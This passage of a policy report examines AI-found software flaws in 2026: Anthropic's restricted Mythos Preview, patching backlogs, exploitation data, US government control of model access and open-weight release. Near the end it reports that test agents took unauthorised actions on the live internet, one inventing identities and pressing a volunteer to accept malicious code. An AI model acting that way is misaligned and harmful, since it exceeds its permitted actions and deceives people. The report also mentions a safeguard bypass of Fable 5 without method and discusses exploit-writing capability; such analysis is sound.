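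Chinese companies can't use any Anthropic model, so some of the gap could come from Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released to the public in February. When Mosk separated the effects of the two models, the increase linked to Mythos Preview fell to about 63%. This may be too low, because the partners were already using Mythos Preview in March, but Mosk counted that month under Opus 4.6.

Mosk also compared the partners with 26 large companies outside China, including Oracle, Adobe and Intel, which could use the same public models as the partners. Relative to these companies, the partners' disclosures increased by only about 40%, and on the usual measure of uncertainty the increase could have been zero. The comparison had to stop in May because some of these companies may have gained access in June, when Oracle's disclosures jumped from 67 a month to more than 700. The partners' lead over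 the Chinese companies was also smaller in April and May than later, so the short period explains part of the difference between the two estimates. Mythos Preview very probably increased disclosures, but the "more than doubled" figure compares its partners with companies that had no Anthropic model at all.

### Who found the flaws and how fast makers fixed them

Mosk checked whether a flood of new reports had slowed repairs, using records from the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to the software's makers. The partners took no longer than before to fix these flaws, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. The organisations that package Linux for users took a median of one day from publication to fix, both before and after the launch. Both measures leave out flaws that have not yet been disclosed, which is where a backlog would build up.

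The number of flaws that the partners' own security teams found and published rose from about four per company each month to 32. This rise is the most direct evidence that the model itself was finding flaws, though it accounts for only about a third of the total increase.

Outside researchers, who earn rewards for reporting flaws, had no access to the model and now had to compete with it. Mosk followed 7,237 of them who had been active in 2024. Those who had worked only on the partners' software reported 57% fewer flaws in that software than researchers with no such history, and about two and a half times as many in the software of other companies outside China. They were as likely as before to be active in a given month. So users of the other companies' software may have gained a little from a model those companies did not have.

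The 57% drop among researchers who had specialised in the partners' software amounts to about one fewer flaw per person every two years, because they found few to begin with. Some of the decline may have started before the launch. But outsiders' total reports to the partners tripled, because newcomers replaced the earlier researchers and sent in far more.

### What happened to attacks

Before the launch, attackers used 1.4% of newly published flaws in the partners' products within a month of publication. After the launch, this share fell by about two thirds relative to Chinese companies. That comparison is shaky because investigators notice attacks on Chinese products a median of 175 days after the flaw is published, compared with the day of publication for the partners' products. But Mosk found a similar fall over three months relative to the 26 large companies outside China.

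The number of exploited flaws did not change detectably. Both before and after the launch, the partners published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers used within three months. Mosk calls the fall in the share of published flaws that were exploited suggestive, and attributes it mainly to the increase in published flaws. Six exploited flaws are 2% of 300 but 1% of 600, and the victims are no better off. The best estimate for the number of exploited flaws is a fall of about a third over three months, with a margin of error that includes a rise of nearly 40%.

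These results weaken one argument against searching for flaws. Rescorla feared that publishing a flaw along with its patch would start attacks that might never have happened otherwise. The partners published far more flaws than before, and the number with exploit code rose by about two thirds, but no corresponding wave of attacks followed within three months. The results don't show that the partners found flaws attackers would otherwise have used. If they did, zero-day attacks on the partners' products should become rarer. Those attacks averaged about four a month and did not clearly fall, but attackers had probably prepared most of the exploits before April, so a benefit could still appear later.

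Mosk can't see attacks that nobody detected, flaws that remain secret, or whether users installed the patches.

### Found, reported and patched

The partners mostly repair their own code with paid staff. Anthropic has also been searching open-source software that other people maintain, and its published counts are much less encouraging about repair.

| Date in 2026 | Flaws the models reported finding | Sent to maintainers | Patched |
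|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 |
| Early September | 26,153 | about 2,500 | 421 |
| Early November | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 |

The May figures come from Anthropic and from Coopersmith's message to a security mailing list, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026). The September figures come from Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). For November, the counts of reports and patches come from Anthropic's dashboard (2026), and the total found comes from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

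Between May and November, Anthropic's models reported about 87 flaws a day, Anthropic and its contractors sent about 21 a day to maintainers, and maintainers patched about three a day. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the reports they already have, even if no more arrived. Many of those reports are recent, though, and some will turn out to need no patch.

Outsiders have found it hard to check these numbers. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained in June that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic would not release the details. Anthropic's ledger, which has an entry for each flaw, listed only 217 as fixed in November, while the dashboard counted 629. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* defines a patched flaw as one patched after Anthropic reported it. The ledger may be out of date, since Garrity found that it had received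 only two bulk updates by September. Anthropic also said in May that it was probably missing patches that maintainers had released without announcing them.

Some findings are false, duplicated or less serious than the model estimated. By May, Anthropic and six security firms had checked 1,752 findings that the model rated as serious. About 91% were real flaws, but only 62% were as serious as the model had estimated. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% serious and the maintainers 51.3%. By November, the ledger listed about 1,650 findings as duplicates, and curl's maintainers had rejected 19 of 34 published reports. VulnCheck, where Garrity works, sells information about flaws and could gain from making Anthropic's findings look poor, but its figures come largely from Anthropic's own records. Even if only half the findings are worth fixing, that is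 far more than maintainers are fixing.

The partners may also have a backlog of undisclosed, unrepaired flaws. Anthropic reported in May that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, most of them unpublished. Mosk's main estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month from the 13 companies in the study. Some of the difference is harmless, because a company can fix a flaw on its own servers without publishing anything. But if much of it consists of unrepaired flaws in software on customers' machines, Mosk's finding that repair did not slow down applies only to the part of the work that was going well.

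### Volunteers and organisations that patch late

An open-source maintainer who receives a vulnerability report has to reproduce the problem, judge how serious it is, write a patch that doesn't break anything else, and release it. Some do this in their spare time. According to Anthropic, several maintainers had little capacity left, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, so 20 such reports could keep a project's only maintainer busy for most of a year.

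Better-staffed teams can keep up with the number of flaws being found. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Companies using Anthropic's public scanning tool on their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference from volunteer-maintained projects largely to companies being able to change their own code directly. Models can also write patches, but a maintainer still has to decide whether to trust them.

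Deadlines are getting shorter nonetheless. Google's Project Zero will cut its deadline from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028 (Arghire, *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*, 2026). Anthropic plans a 30-day deadline for serious flaws from January 2027 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues*, 2026). Shorter deadlines make sense if attackers can now find the same flaws quickly and makers can patch them quickly. In the deadline model used earlier for CERT and Google, 90 days was best when half of the unfinished patches took at least another 15 days. If a volunteer's backlog raises that to 45 days, the best deadline becomes 270 days, or 180 if attackers secretly know four in ten of the flaws instead of one in ten. A deadline that suits Microsoft could therefore expose the users of a volunteer project. Limiting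 how many reports a finder sends to one project at a time would help more than lengthening every deadline.

After the maintainer releases a patch, any further delay comes from the people who have to install it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) examined disclosures and attacks across the industry. Disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to Mascellino's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026). Attackers exploited 18 flaws a month in 2026, up from 10.5 a month in 2025. Most of the increase came from flaws that were already public, which rose from about 2.5 a month to seven. Zero-days rose from eight a month to 11, though they jumped to 22 in August.

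Google suspects that attackers are using AI to study patches and turn them into exploits. In one case, an AI agent from the company Hacktron found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's software for remote technical support. One group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of its publication, and five more groups were doing so within a week.

Google's figures have no comparison group, so they can't show how much of the increase AI caused. Greig (2026) notes in *Google* that a handful of companies, including Oracle and TOTOLINK, published many of the extra flaws. The figures also don't contradict Mosk, who studied a few well-resourced companies and compared their attack counts with those of other large companies only for flaws published up to May. Few of the flaws Anthropic found seem to have helped attackers so far. VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic and knew of attacks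 using only two.

Suppose a hospital takes 30 days to install each patch and attackers need four days to write an exploit from it. Each patch then leaves the hospital exposed to a publicly known attack for 26 days. If the makers of its software release two serious patches a month, the hospital is exposed to an average of 1.7 such attacks at a time. If they release four, the average rises to 3.5, and the hospital would have to install patches within 17 days to bring it back to 1.7. The additional patches also remove flaws that someone might have exploited in secret, but they protect the hospital only once it installs them. A hospital that patches within four days therefore benefits from the extra searching for flaws, but the searching only adds risk for a hospital whose equipment no longer receives updates.

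### OpenAI's plan for telling people in stages

In October 2026 OpenAI proposed a procedure for handling critical flaws in software that many other products contain. The procedure grew out of two months of work on two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites (Zorz, 2026, *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*). Calif, the firm that had reported Mythos Preview's wolfSSL flaw, found one of the PHP flaws using an OpenAI model. The security company Wiz independently found both.

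1. The maintainers and researchers confirm the flaw, write a fix, and use AI models to look for ways around it.
2. Organisations that protect many others get an early warning. A web-hosting company, for example, could test a temporary defence.
3. Governments are told. For PHP, these included the White House, CISA and foreign partners.
4. The maintainers tell a wider group of distributors and operators.
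5. The patch comes out, and the people who prepared it help others install it.

OpenAI would decide which organisations hear early based on how many others they protect, how long they need to prepare, and whether they can keep a secret. The maintainers have the final say. This is better than a developer's private list because the criteria are public and apply equally to similar organisations. It also addresses the days between a patch's release and its installation, when most of the new attacks in Google's data seem to have occurred.

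The early warnings again depend on many people keeping a secret. OpenAI acknowledges that even limited details can reveal a flaw, and would change the schedule if one leaked. Governments learn of the flaw before most operators do, and nothing in the plan as Zorz reports it would stop an intelligence agency from using it in the meantime. OpenAI has also asked for views on whether governments or operators should use a flaw to break into and patch systems they own or may lawfully manage but can no longer log in to. This much more intrusive step could protect neglected machines, but it would require strict proof of who is entitled to enter them.

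### Why fixing one flaw at a time may not be enough

In *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse*, Alex Gaynor, a security engineer who works for Anthropic, argues that faster patching is the wrong goal. When a new tool suddenly reveals thousands of flaws, Gaynor writes, a team that fixes them one at a time will either fall behind or have no time for anything else. Many flaws have the same cause, so Gaynor thinks the team should remove the cause.

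Gaynor once helped a team whose program built every database command by pasting in whatever text a visitor had typed, so an attacker could type a command and the database would run it. The team wrote a single function that always kept visitors' text separate from commands, moved every command to it, and set up an automatic check that rejected any other method. This fixed thousands of flaws in a week or two, without anyone examining them one by one, and stopped programmers from adding new ones.

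Gaynor thinks the queue will never shrink without such a project, though overworked maintainers might say they have no time for it, and Gaynor accepts that individual repairs will take slightly longer at first. Gaynor says six of the ten most common causes of the flaws that attackers used in 2025 could be removed in this general way.

In Mosk's data, about 36% of the partners' flaws were errors in handling memory, which programmers can largely prevent by rewriting code in a language that doesn't allow them. Models can help with the rewriting, as Anthropic points out, but replacing old code can also introduce new mistakes. More than half of the partners' flaws before the launch were of kinds that no automatic test can confirm, such as forgetting to check whether a user is allowed to see a file. Better tools can make these flaws rarer, but no single change removes them, so maintainers would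 still have many to fix individually.

If defenders' head start is meant to last until the partners have repaired most of the flaws the model can find, six months was not enough. The partners' disclosures were still well above the old level in September. Removing whole classes of flaw would shorten the time needed, but a developer can't do that for software it doesn't control.

### Benefits for whom

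Restricted access did better on the benefit test than leaving the model unused. Partners found more serious flaws, repaired the ones they published at the usual speed, and did not suffer a detectable increase in attacks. Mosk's comparison can't show whether restriction was better than releasing the model to everyone in April. Neither the partners' attackers nor the other companies' attackers had Mythos Preview, so the data contain no example of what happens when attackers and defenders get such a model at the same time.

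The gains also went mainly to people who use the partners' products, whatever their country. A hospital in Shanghai that runs Windows benefits from Microsoft's access, while a family in Brazil with a Tenda router gets nothing from it. Chinese companies had their own AI models, but these were weaker. Mosk cites a US government test in which Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 for writing exploits and Mythos Preview scored 57.2.

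Mosk compares the exclusion of Chinese and Russian companies to an export control set by a private firm. There is a reasonable security argument for the exclusion, since China's two-day reporting rule would give the government early notice of any flaws a company found in its own products. That argument doesn't apply to a small software maker in Kenya or India that wasn't on the list, or to outside researchers who lost work to a tool they couldn't use. It also applies more to sharing the model than to sharing its findings. Anthropic could search a Chinese router's software itself and report the flaws to the maker. The Chinese government would still learn of them early, which is a real drawback, but a family in Brazil that uses the router would have a patch to install.

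## US government control over access, June to December 2026

In April 2026, no American official had clear authority to decide who could use Mythos Preview. Two months later, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw the two models that followed it, then decided which American organisations would be the first to regain access to the more dangerous one.

The conflict had begun when Anthropic refused to lift its limits on military use. In March, according to VPN Central's *NSA reportedly uses Anthropic’s Mythos despite Pentagon blacklist*, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products might endanger military systems. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* reports that Anthropic sued and a federal judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action.

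The label didn't stop the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, from using Mythos Preview. Reuters could not immediately verify this when it was reported in April, according to Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026), but later accounts from officials support it. The White House was also negotiating to use the model elsewhere in government. Even officials who disliked Anthropic conceded that its tools could help national security, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). So the dispute was probably more about who set the terms for using Anthropic's software than about whether it was safe to run.

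### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He had called off a signing in May hours before it was due, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. The May draft would have given the government 90 days with a new model, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). The final order allows up to 30 days, which the White House adviser David Sacks called a "game changer" because companies could comply without delaying a release.

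The spy agencies and the Commerce Department had also disagreed over which of them should do the testing, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). The order gave the NSA the main role in testing.

1. The NSA, the Treasury and CISA develop a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests for how well a model can carry out cyber attacks.
2. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models".
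3. The developer of such a model may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose together which partners get the model early.

The order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing of AI models. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 30 days to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws, and told CISA to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI tools for defence.

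Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objected that only part of this is voluntary, because a developer can withhold its model but can't refuse the label, or see or contest the test behind it. The objection is correct, though the order attaches no duty to the label, and officials may share their results with the developer. The objection would matter much more if another department used the label to decide which models to restrict. The order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not rely on it to challenge a mistaken result.

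The 30 days of government access come before even the developer's other partners get the model. If Anthropic had followed this schedule with Mythos Preview, the NSA could have used it for a month while Microsoft and the Linux Foundation waited. Anthropic's own search of open-source software found about 87 possible flaws a day. At that rate, the NSA would have found about 2,600 in 30 days, before any outside defender had the model. Many would have been false alarms or duplicates, but the rest would have been zero-days held by an agency that attacks foreign networks. The order allows the government and the developer to agree on limits to how officials use the model, but it does not require them to rule out attacks.

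### The export directive of 12 June

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June: Fable 5 for the public, with strict safeguards, and Mythos 5 for selected defenders, with fewer safeguards. Three days later, the US government ordered it to suspend access for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

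Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. Export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export, which is why the directive applied to people inside the country. It also affected companies whose products sent requests to Fable 5, since any foreign employee using such a product might be using the model.

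The government acted after Amazon reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The administration feared that military or intelligence agencies in China, Russia and other countries could misuse the models, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). But the directive gave no details, and Anthropic complained that it had received evidence only verbally.

Anthropic replied that the flaws described in the report were minor and that models already on sale could find them too. It argued that if officials recalled every model whose safeguards someone had bypassed in a minor way, no company could release anything. It still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set by statute that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

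Anthropic's later tests support its account of the report. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. The report demonstrated one exploit, which every model Anthropic tried could reproduce. Anthropic adds that testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) considered its safeguards extremely strong. However, Anthropic had a great deal of business at stake, and the government did not give an equally detailed account.

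When officials first hear that someone has bypassed a model's safeguards, they can't know how much the method unlocks. If it unlocks everything, waiting a week for a proper review could be disastrous, so a short suspension is defensible even if the report turns out to be trivial. But the suspension needs written reasons and a date for deciding whether to continue it. Comparing the report with what older models could do was an obvious early step, and it didn't require settling how dangerous Fable 5 was in general.

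On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, nearly three weeks after the shutdown. Foreign partners still had to wait for Mythos 5 while Anthropic and the government discussed who should have it. In a letter seen by Reuters, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for its current and future models, and report malicious activity. He added that the department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed.

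### How voluntary the scheme became

Anthropic also announced that it would give officials expanded early access to models and safeguards, show them its reports on attackers before publication, and reserve computing power for government tests. Some of this continued work begun nearly two years earlier. But Anthropic had just lost its two newest models for most of a month and could lose them again, so it was not in a good position to refuse.

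The directive did not formally contradict the order's promise of no licensing, because that promise limits only what officials can do under one section of the order and leaves powers from other laws untouched. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) called the scheme voluntary in form but pointed to the institutions it created, including the NSA's classified tests. By July the Commerce Department had added a penalty that was not in the order.

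The government could also limit access by asking. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners because officials asked it to, and delayed the public release until July. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that this wasn't "quite the process that we think is optimal". A request is harder to contest than a directive, because there may be no document for a court to examine and the company can always say it agreed.

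### Which agencies had the models

In April the NSA and CAISI were using or testing Mythos Preview, but CISA, which defends civilian government networks, was not. Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic had briefed CISA on the model. It isn't clear whether turmoil inside the agency had slowed it down. CISA had lost about a third of its staff since the start of 2025, and the president's budget proposed removing up to 766 more employees. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) traces these cuts partly to Trump's anger at a former director who had defended the security of the 2020 election. The agency's acting director has since told employees it plans to hire.

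Officials discussed making CISA the centre for scanning every federal agency's networks with Mythos, according to *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (Washington Technology, 2026). *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency got full access around 10 June, but no clear guidance from the White House about using it. By July a CISA team was searching the government's own code for flaws, according to Reuters sources cited in *CISA Deploys Anthropic’s Mythos AI to Hunt Vulnerabilities in U.S. Government Code* (Paganini, 2026).

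In early June, a presidential memorandum told intelligence and defence agencies to make the most advanced models available to their staff without delay. The export directive came days later, and Anthropic's shutdown then cut off parts of the NSA from Mythos 5 for a time, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. Some analysts may have kept earlier versions. The directive was aimed at foreign spies, and its effect on the NSA suggests that the officials who wrote it had not checked who was using the model.

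In the same episode, Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours. An editor at The Economist later wrote that, according to an American official, Warner had misunderstood and the work was an authorised test of internal networks. This account leaves open how many systems Mythos entered. The public can't settle the matter because its only evidence is Warner's account of a private conversation and the official's reported claim that he misunderstood it.

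Officials told the New York Times that by August the NSA was using Mythos experimentally to test the defences of American military networks and to assess how well the model could find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said that month, "We want access to all the models". He did not name the companies the agency was talking to, or say whether any had given it an unreleased model.

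Access can mean several arrangements, and they leave different things in the government's hands.

| Arrangement | Who has the weights | Who learns of the flaws |
|---|---|---|
| An agency uses the developer's own service | The developer | The agency, and the developer if it keeps records |
| The model runs inside a government network | The developer and the government's network | The agency |
| The developer searches and reports to officials | The developer | Both |

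In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Running a model on a network cut off from the internet requires putting a copy of its weights there. This keeps secret work hidden from the developer, but the developer can no longer notice misuse and end access, and that ability was the best reason for leaving the capability with a private company. An insider could also steal the additional copy.

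### Gold Eagle

The clearinghouse opened on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. It brings together the White House, CISA, the Treasury and the Pentagon with operators of critical infrastructure and open-source organisations that the government didn't name, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). It is meant to collect reports of flaws, identify the most urgent, and coordinate repairs, but it can't order a company to fix anything. At the launch, the administration had not announced which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect the reports.

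*White House bets on AI clearinghouse to close gap* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that analysts doubted from the start whether the clearinghouse would get flaws fixed as well as found. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government had promised too much, but that the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. The backlog of unpatched flaws from Anthropic's search of open-source software supports the analysts' doubt.

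Gold Eagle could still save maintainers a lot of work by removing duplicate reports. In the earlier example of a program with 1,000 flaws, 100 easy to find and 900 hard, one run of a model finds 90 easy flaws and nine hard ones. If five companies each run a similar model and report what they find, the maintainers receive 495 reports. Together, the five runs find nearly all the easy flaws but only about 44 of the hard ones, so the reports describe about 144 different flaws, and 351 of them are repeats. A clearinghouse that merged the repeats would cut the maintainers' reading by about 70%. The order's instruction to "deconflict" scanning, so that companies don't all search the same code, could prevent some of this duplication.

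But merging reports also produces a single list of unpatched flaws from many companies, which is worth more than any one company's list to a thief, and also to the NSA, which helped form the clearinghouse. The order does not require anyone to publish the flaws, and heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* concludes that the NSA and other agencies will decide if and when makers fix them. That is a fair worry about flaws the clearinghouse finds itself, since officials may be the only people who know of them. It goes too far for flaws that companies report to Gold Eagle, because those companies remain free to tell the makers as well.

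The order does not ban using the clearinghouse's reports for attacks, and it does not mention the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The government would give up little by adding a ban, because a company that suspects the NSA of exploiting its reports will send fewer of them or wait until it has a patch. The agency would then lose access to the flaws as well as the repairs.

### From summer to December

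In early August the White House told developers that its testing programme would exclude open-weight models. On the same day Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said the administration wanted the whole world to adopt American open-source AI, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). The exclusion is hard to justify on security grounds, because no later directive can recall an open-weight model once it is released. The government therefore has more reason to test these models before release than any other kind.

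Cairncross also argued that AI moves too fast for regulation, and that a set of rules would be obsolete within 48 hours of officials finishing it. A fixed test score may well go out of date that quickly, because the next model would beat it, though the NSA could update the order's own benchmark as often as it liked. Procedural rules, such as a duty to give reasons in writing or to review a suspension within a week, would not go out of date this way because they don't depend on how capable the models are. The June directive would have been easier to defend if such rules had existed.

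On 4 October Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, the Washington Examiner reported. Trump chose the official who oversees the spy agencies rather than someone from commerce or civilian defence. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026), Michael Klare had described the two June directives as a more "custodial" stance towards AI, and by October much of that custodial role belonged to intelligence officials.

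Congress had still not passed a law on who may use such models. On 2 December Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit, told two House subcommittees that the country needed "Congressional leadership to shore up our institutions" (Leiserson, 2026, *Upheaval, Action, Leadership*). He cited three recent cyber incidents and a technology outage as examples.

### Whether an agency should keep what it finds

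In *After the Flood*, Jason Healey and Michael Daniel (2026) argue that the US government needs to change how it decides which software flaws to keep for attacks, because AI is about to uncover so many. Daniel wrote the nine questions of 2014, and Healey estimated the size of the government's stockpile. They also point out that civilians weren't the only ones who wanted disclosure, since the NSA's own hackers thought some flaws were so dangerous that software makers should be told.

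The existing process assumes that officials can look at each flaw. If agencies began to submit 1,000 a month, every member of the board would have to read almost 50 notices each working day to decide whether to object. If the board met once a month for eight hours and spent half an hour on each disputed flaw, it could debate 16. The other 984 would follow the default rule, so the choice of default would matter far more than the quality of the board's discussions. If the default were to keep a flaw until the board reached it, the government would hold nearly all of them and the queue would grow every month. Makers would hear about nearly all of them if the default were instead to report a flaw unless the board voted to keep it.

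An agency would give up less by reporting flaws by default than it would have when people searched by hand, because it needs only one way into a target. Suppose a model finds 40 flaws in a mail server that both a hostile ministry and hundreds of hospitals use. If the agency reports 39 and keeps one until its operation ends, it loses only spares, which it can easily replace while flaws remain plentiful, as OpenAI's run against Linux showed. In practice the agency would want two or three in reserve in case the target patches the first one, but it has no good reason to keep all 40.

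AI could leave governments with fewer exploits, according to *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026). If software makers repair most of the flaws that AI models can find, each remaining flaw will be harder to replace, and agencies will be keener to keep it secret. But rivals with similar models will also be less likely to find it, so keeping it secret will be less risky. The case for keeping flaws secret is therefore weakest now, when a model finds thousands of flaws and any rival's model can find many of the same ones. It could become stronger after years of repairs.

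An agency could also report a flaw to the software's maker at once and keep using it until the target installs the patch. The 2014 paper "Lawful Hacking" proposed something close to this for the police. The agency would usually get weeks of use, since makers take time to write patches and targets take time to install them, and its spying would not delay anyone's repair. Weeks of use would not have replaced an exploit as long-lived as EternalBlue. An attack may also reveal the exploit to the target, who could then use it against others who have not yet installed the patch. Even so, for most flaws in widely used software, this is better for the public than a year of secrecy followed by a review.

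Volunteer maintainers already can't keep up with Anthropic's reports, so most of another 984 a month from the government would sit in the queue, with more people knowing about each unfixed flaw. The agency should send a tested patch with every report and start with flaws that attackers could exploit remotely on many machines. It could reasonably delay some of the other reports to avoid overloading maintainers, as long as no one was exploiting those flaws in the meantime. Someone outside the agency would have to check that these conditions were met, because outsiders couldn't otherwise distinguish such a delay from retention.

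### An elected government as holder

An American president has a better claim than Anthropic to decide who may use such a model, at least where Americans are concerned. Voters chose the president and can choose another, and Congress can change the law. But the claim is weaker the less voters or legislators have considered the decision. Congress never voted on Executive Order 14409. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump had revoked. If presidents can create, revoke and partly restore a policy by signature alone, a hospital can't plan around it and nobody has had to win a public argument for it.

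Voters can hold a government to its trust, as Locke wanted, only if they have some evidence of what it did. The NSA's benchmark is secret, and there were reports in June that the government had told CAISI to stop publishing its tests of frontier models. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, raised these reports with the administration in his *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). It makes sense to keep individual test questions secret, because a developer could otherwise train a model to do badly on them and avoid the label. But publishing a score, or the name of a model that has crossed the threshold, gives attackers very little help. Britain's AI Security Institute has published such results for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 without any known harm.

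The state is more accountable than a private holder because courts can restrain it. A judge restrained the Pentagon in its dispute with Anthropic, whereas an organisation that Anthropic turns away has no outside body to appeal to. This advantage is smaller when the government acts quickly. Anthropic obeyed the June directive the same evening and spent the next eighteen days negotiating, which was more promising than a lawsuit that might have lasted months. Only the company could realistically have sued, and a defender who lost Mythos 5 in the middle of a repair had no obvious way to make anyone explain why.

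The NSA's interest in attack is the most serious objection to giving it so many roles. It decides which models are dangerous, may get them before outside defenders do, helps run the place where flaws are reported, and breaks into foreign networks. Cyber Command, the military force that works beside it, is also bringing AI into attack and defence. Its chief AI officer wants operators to be able to switch between models from any supplier, including open-source ones from China, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). Operators could then use another model if one company refused to help with an attack. Kosiba says people will always check that the NSA's use of AI complies with the law, but surveillance law mainly protects Americans, and complying with it would not oblige the agency to report a flaw.

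The obvious remedy is to give the tests and the clearinghouse to CISA or CAISI, with the NSA advising them. However, the NSA knows far more about attacks than either agency, and CISA has been losing the people it would need. Dahl's distinction between kinds of knowledge applies here. The NSA's skill is a reason to have its staff write the tests, but it does not justify letting its director decide how to act on the results, since that decision also affects hospitals and banks.

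Government custody doesn't guarantee safe handling. In August the AI Security Institute disclosed that agents it was testing, running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. One agent invented online identities and pressed a volunteer to accept malicious code into an open-source project. The volunteer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

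It is hard to tell whether any of this made Americans safer. Aspen Digital criticises the government for putting restrictions on models ahead of help for critical infrastructure. The order promised help to rural hospitals and local utilities, but the agency responsible for providing it had lost a third of its staff. Switching off Mythos 5 also immediately took a tool away from defenders. The shutdown may have prevented attacks that nobody will ever hear about, but on the evidence Anthropic published, an attacker blocked from using Fable 5 in the reported way could have used an older model instead.

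Foreigners had no say. The directive sorted people by nationality, so an American criminal was formally allowed to use Fable 5 while a German hospital's security team was not. Both lost access, but only because Anthropic could not tell American users from foreign ones. American organisations were the first to regain access to Mythos 5. Some European politicians called Washington's power to shut off a model a "kill switch". Europeans at least had governments that could complain on their behalf and money to spend on alternatives. A small software maker in Kenya could not vote for the president who issued the order or apply to the officials who lifted it.

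## Wide release and open-weight models from June 2026

A small software maker in Kenya had no way to join Project Glasswing. But around the end of August 2026, it could download GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, without anyone's permission. GLM-5.3 wrote exploits nearly as well as Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had withheld in April. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in Anthropic's analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived".

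Developers can release a model widely by hosting it with safeguards against misuse, hosting it without safeguards, or publishing its weights. When developers host a model, they run it on their own computers and answer requests over the internet.

| Kind of release | Example from 2026 | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted with safeguards | Claude Fable 5, from June | Block requests, ban users, withdraw the model |
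| Hosted without effective safeguards | Kimi K3, in its first days in July | Ban users, withdraw the model |
| Downloadable weights | GLM-5.3, from late August | Nothing about copies already downloaded |

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. While the model was only hosted, Moonshot could have switched it off. British and American government testers found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits or attack networks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

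### How Fable 5 blocks a request

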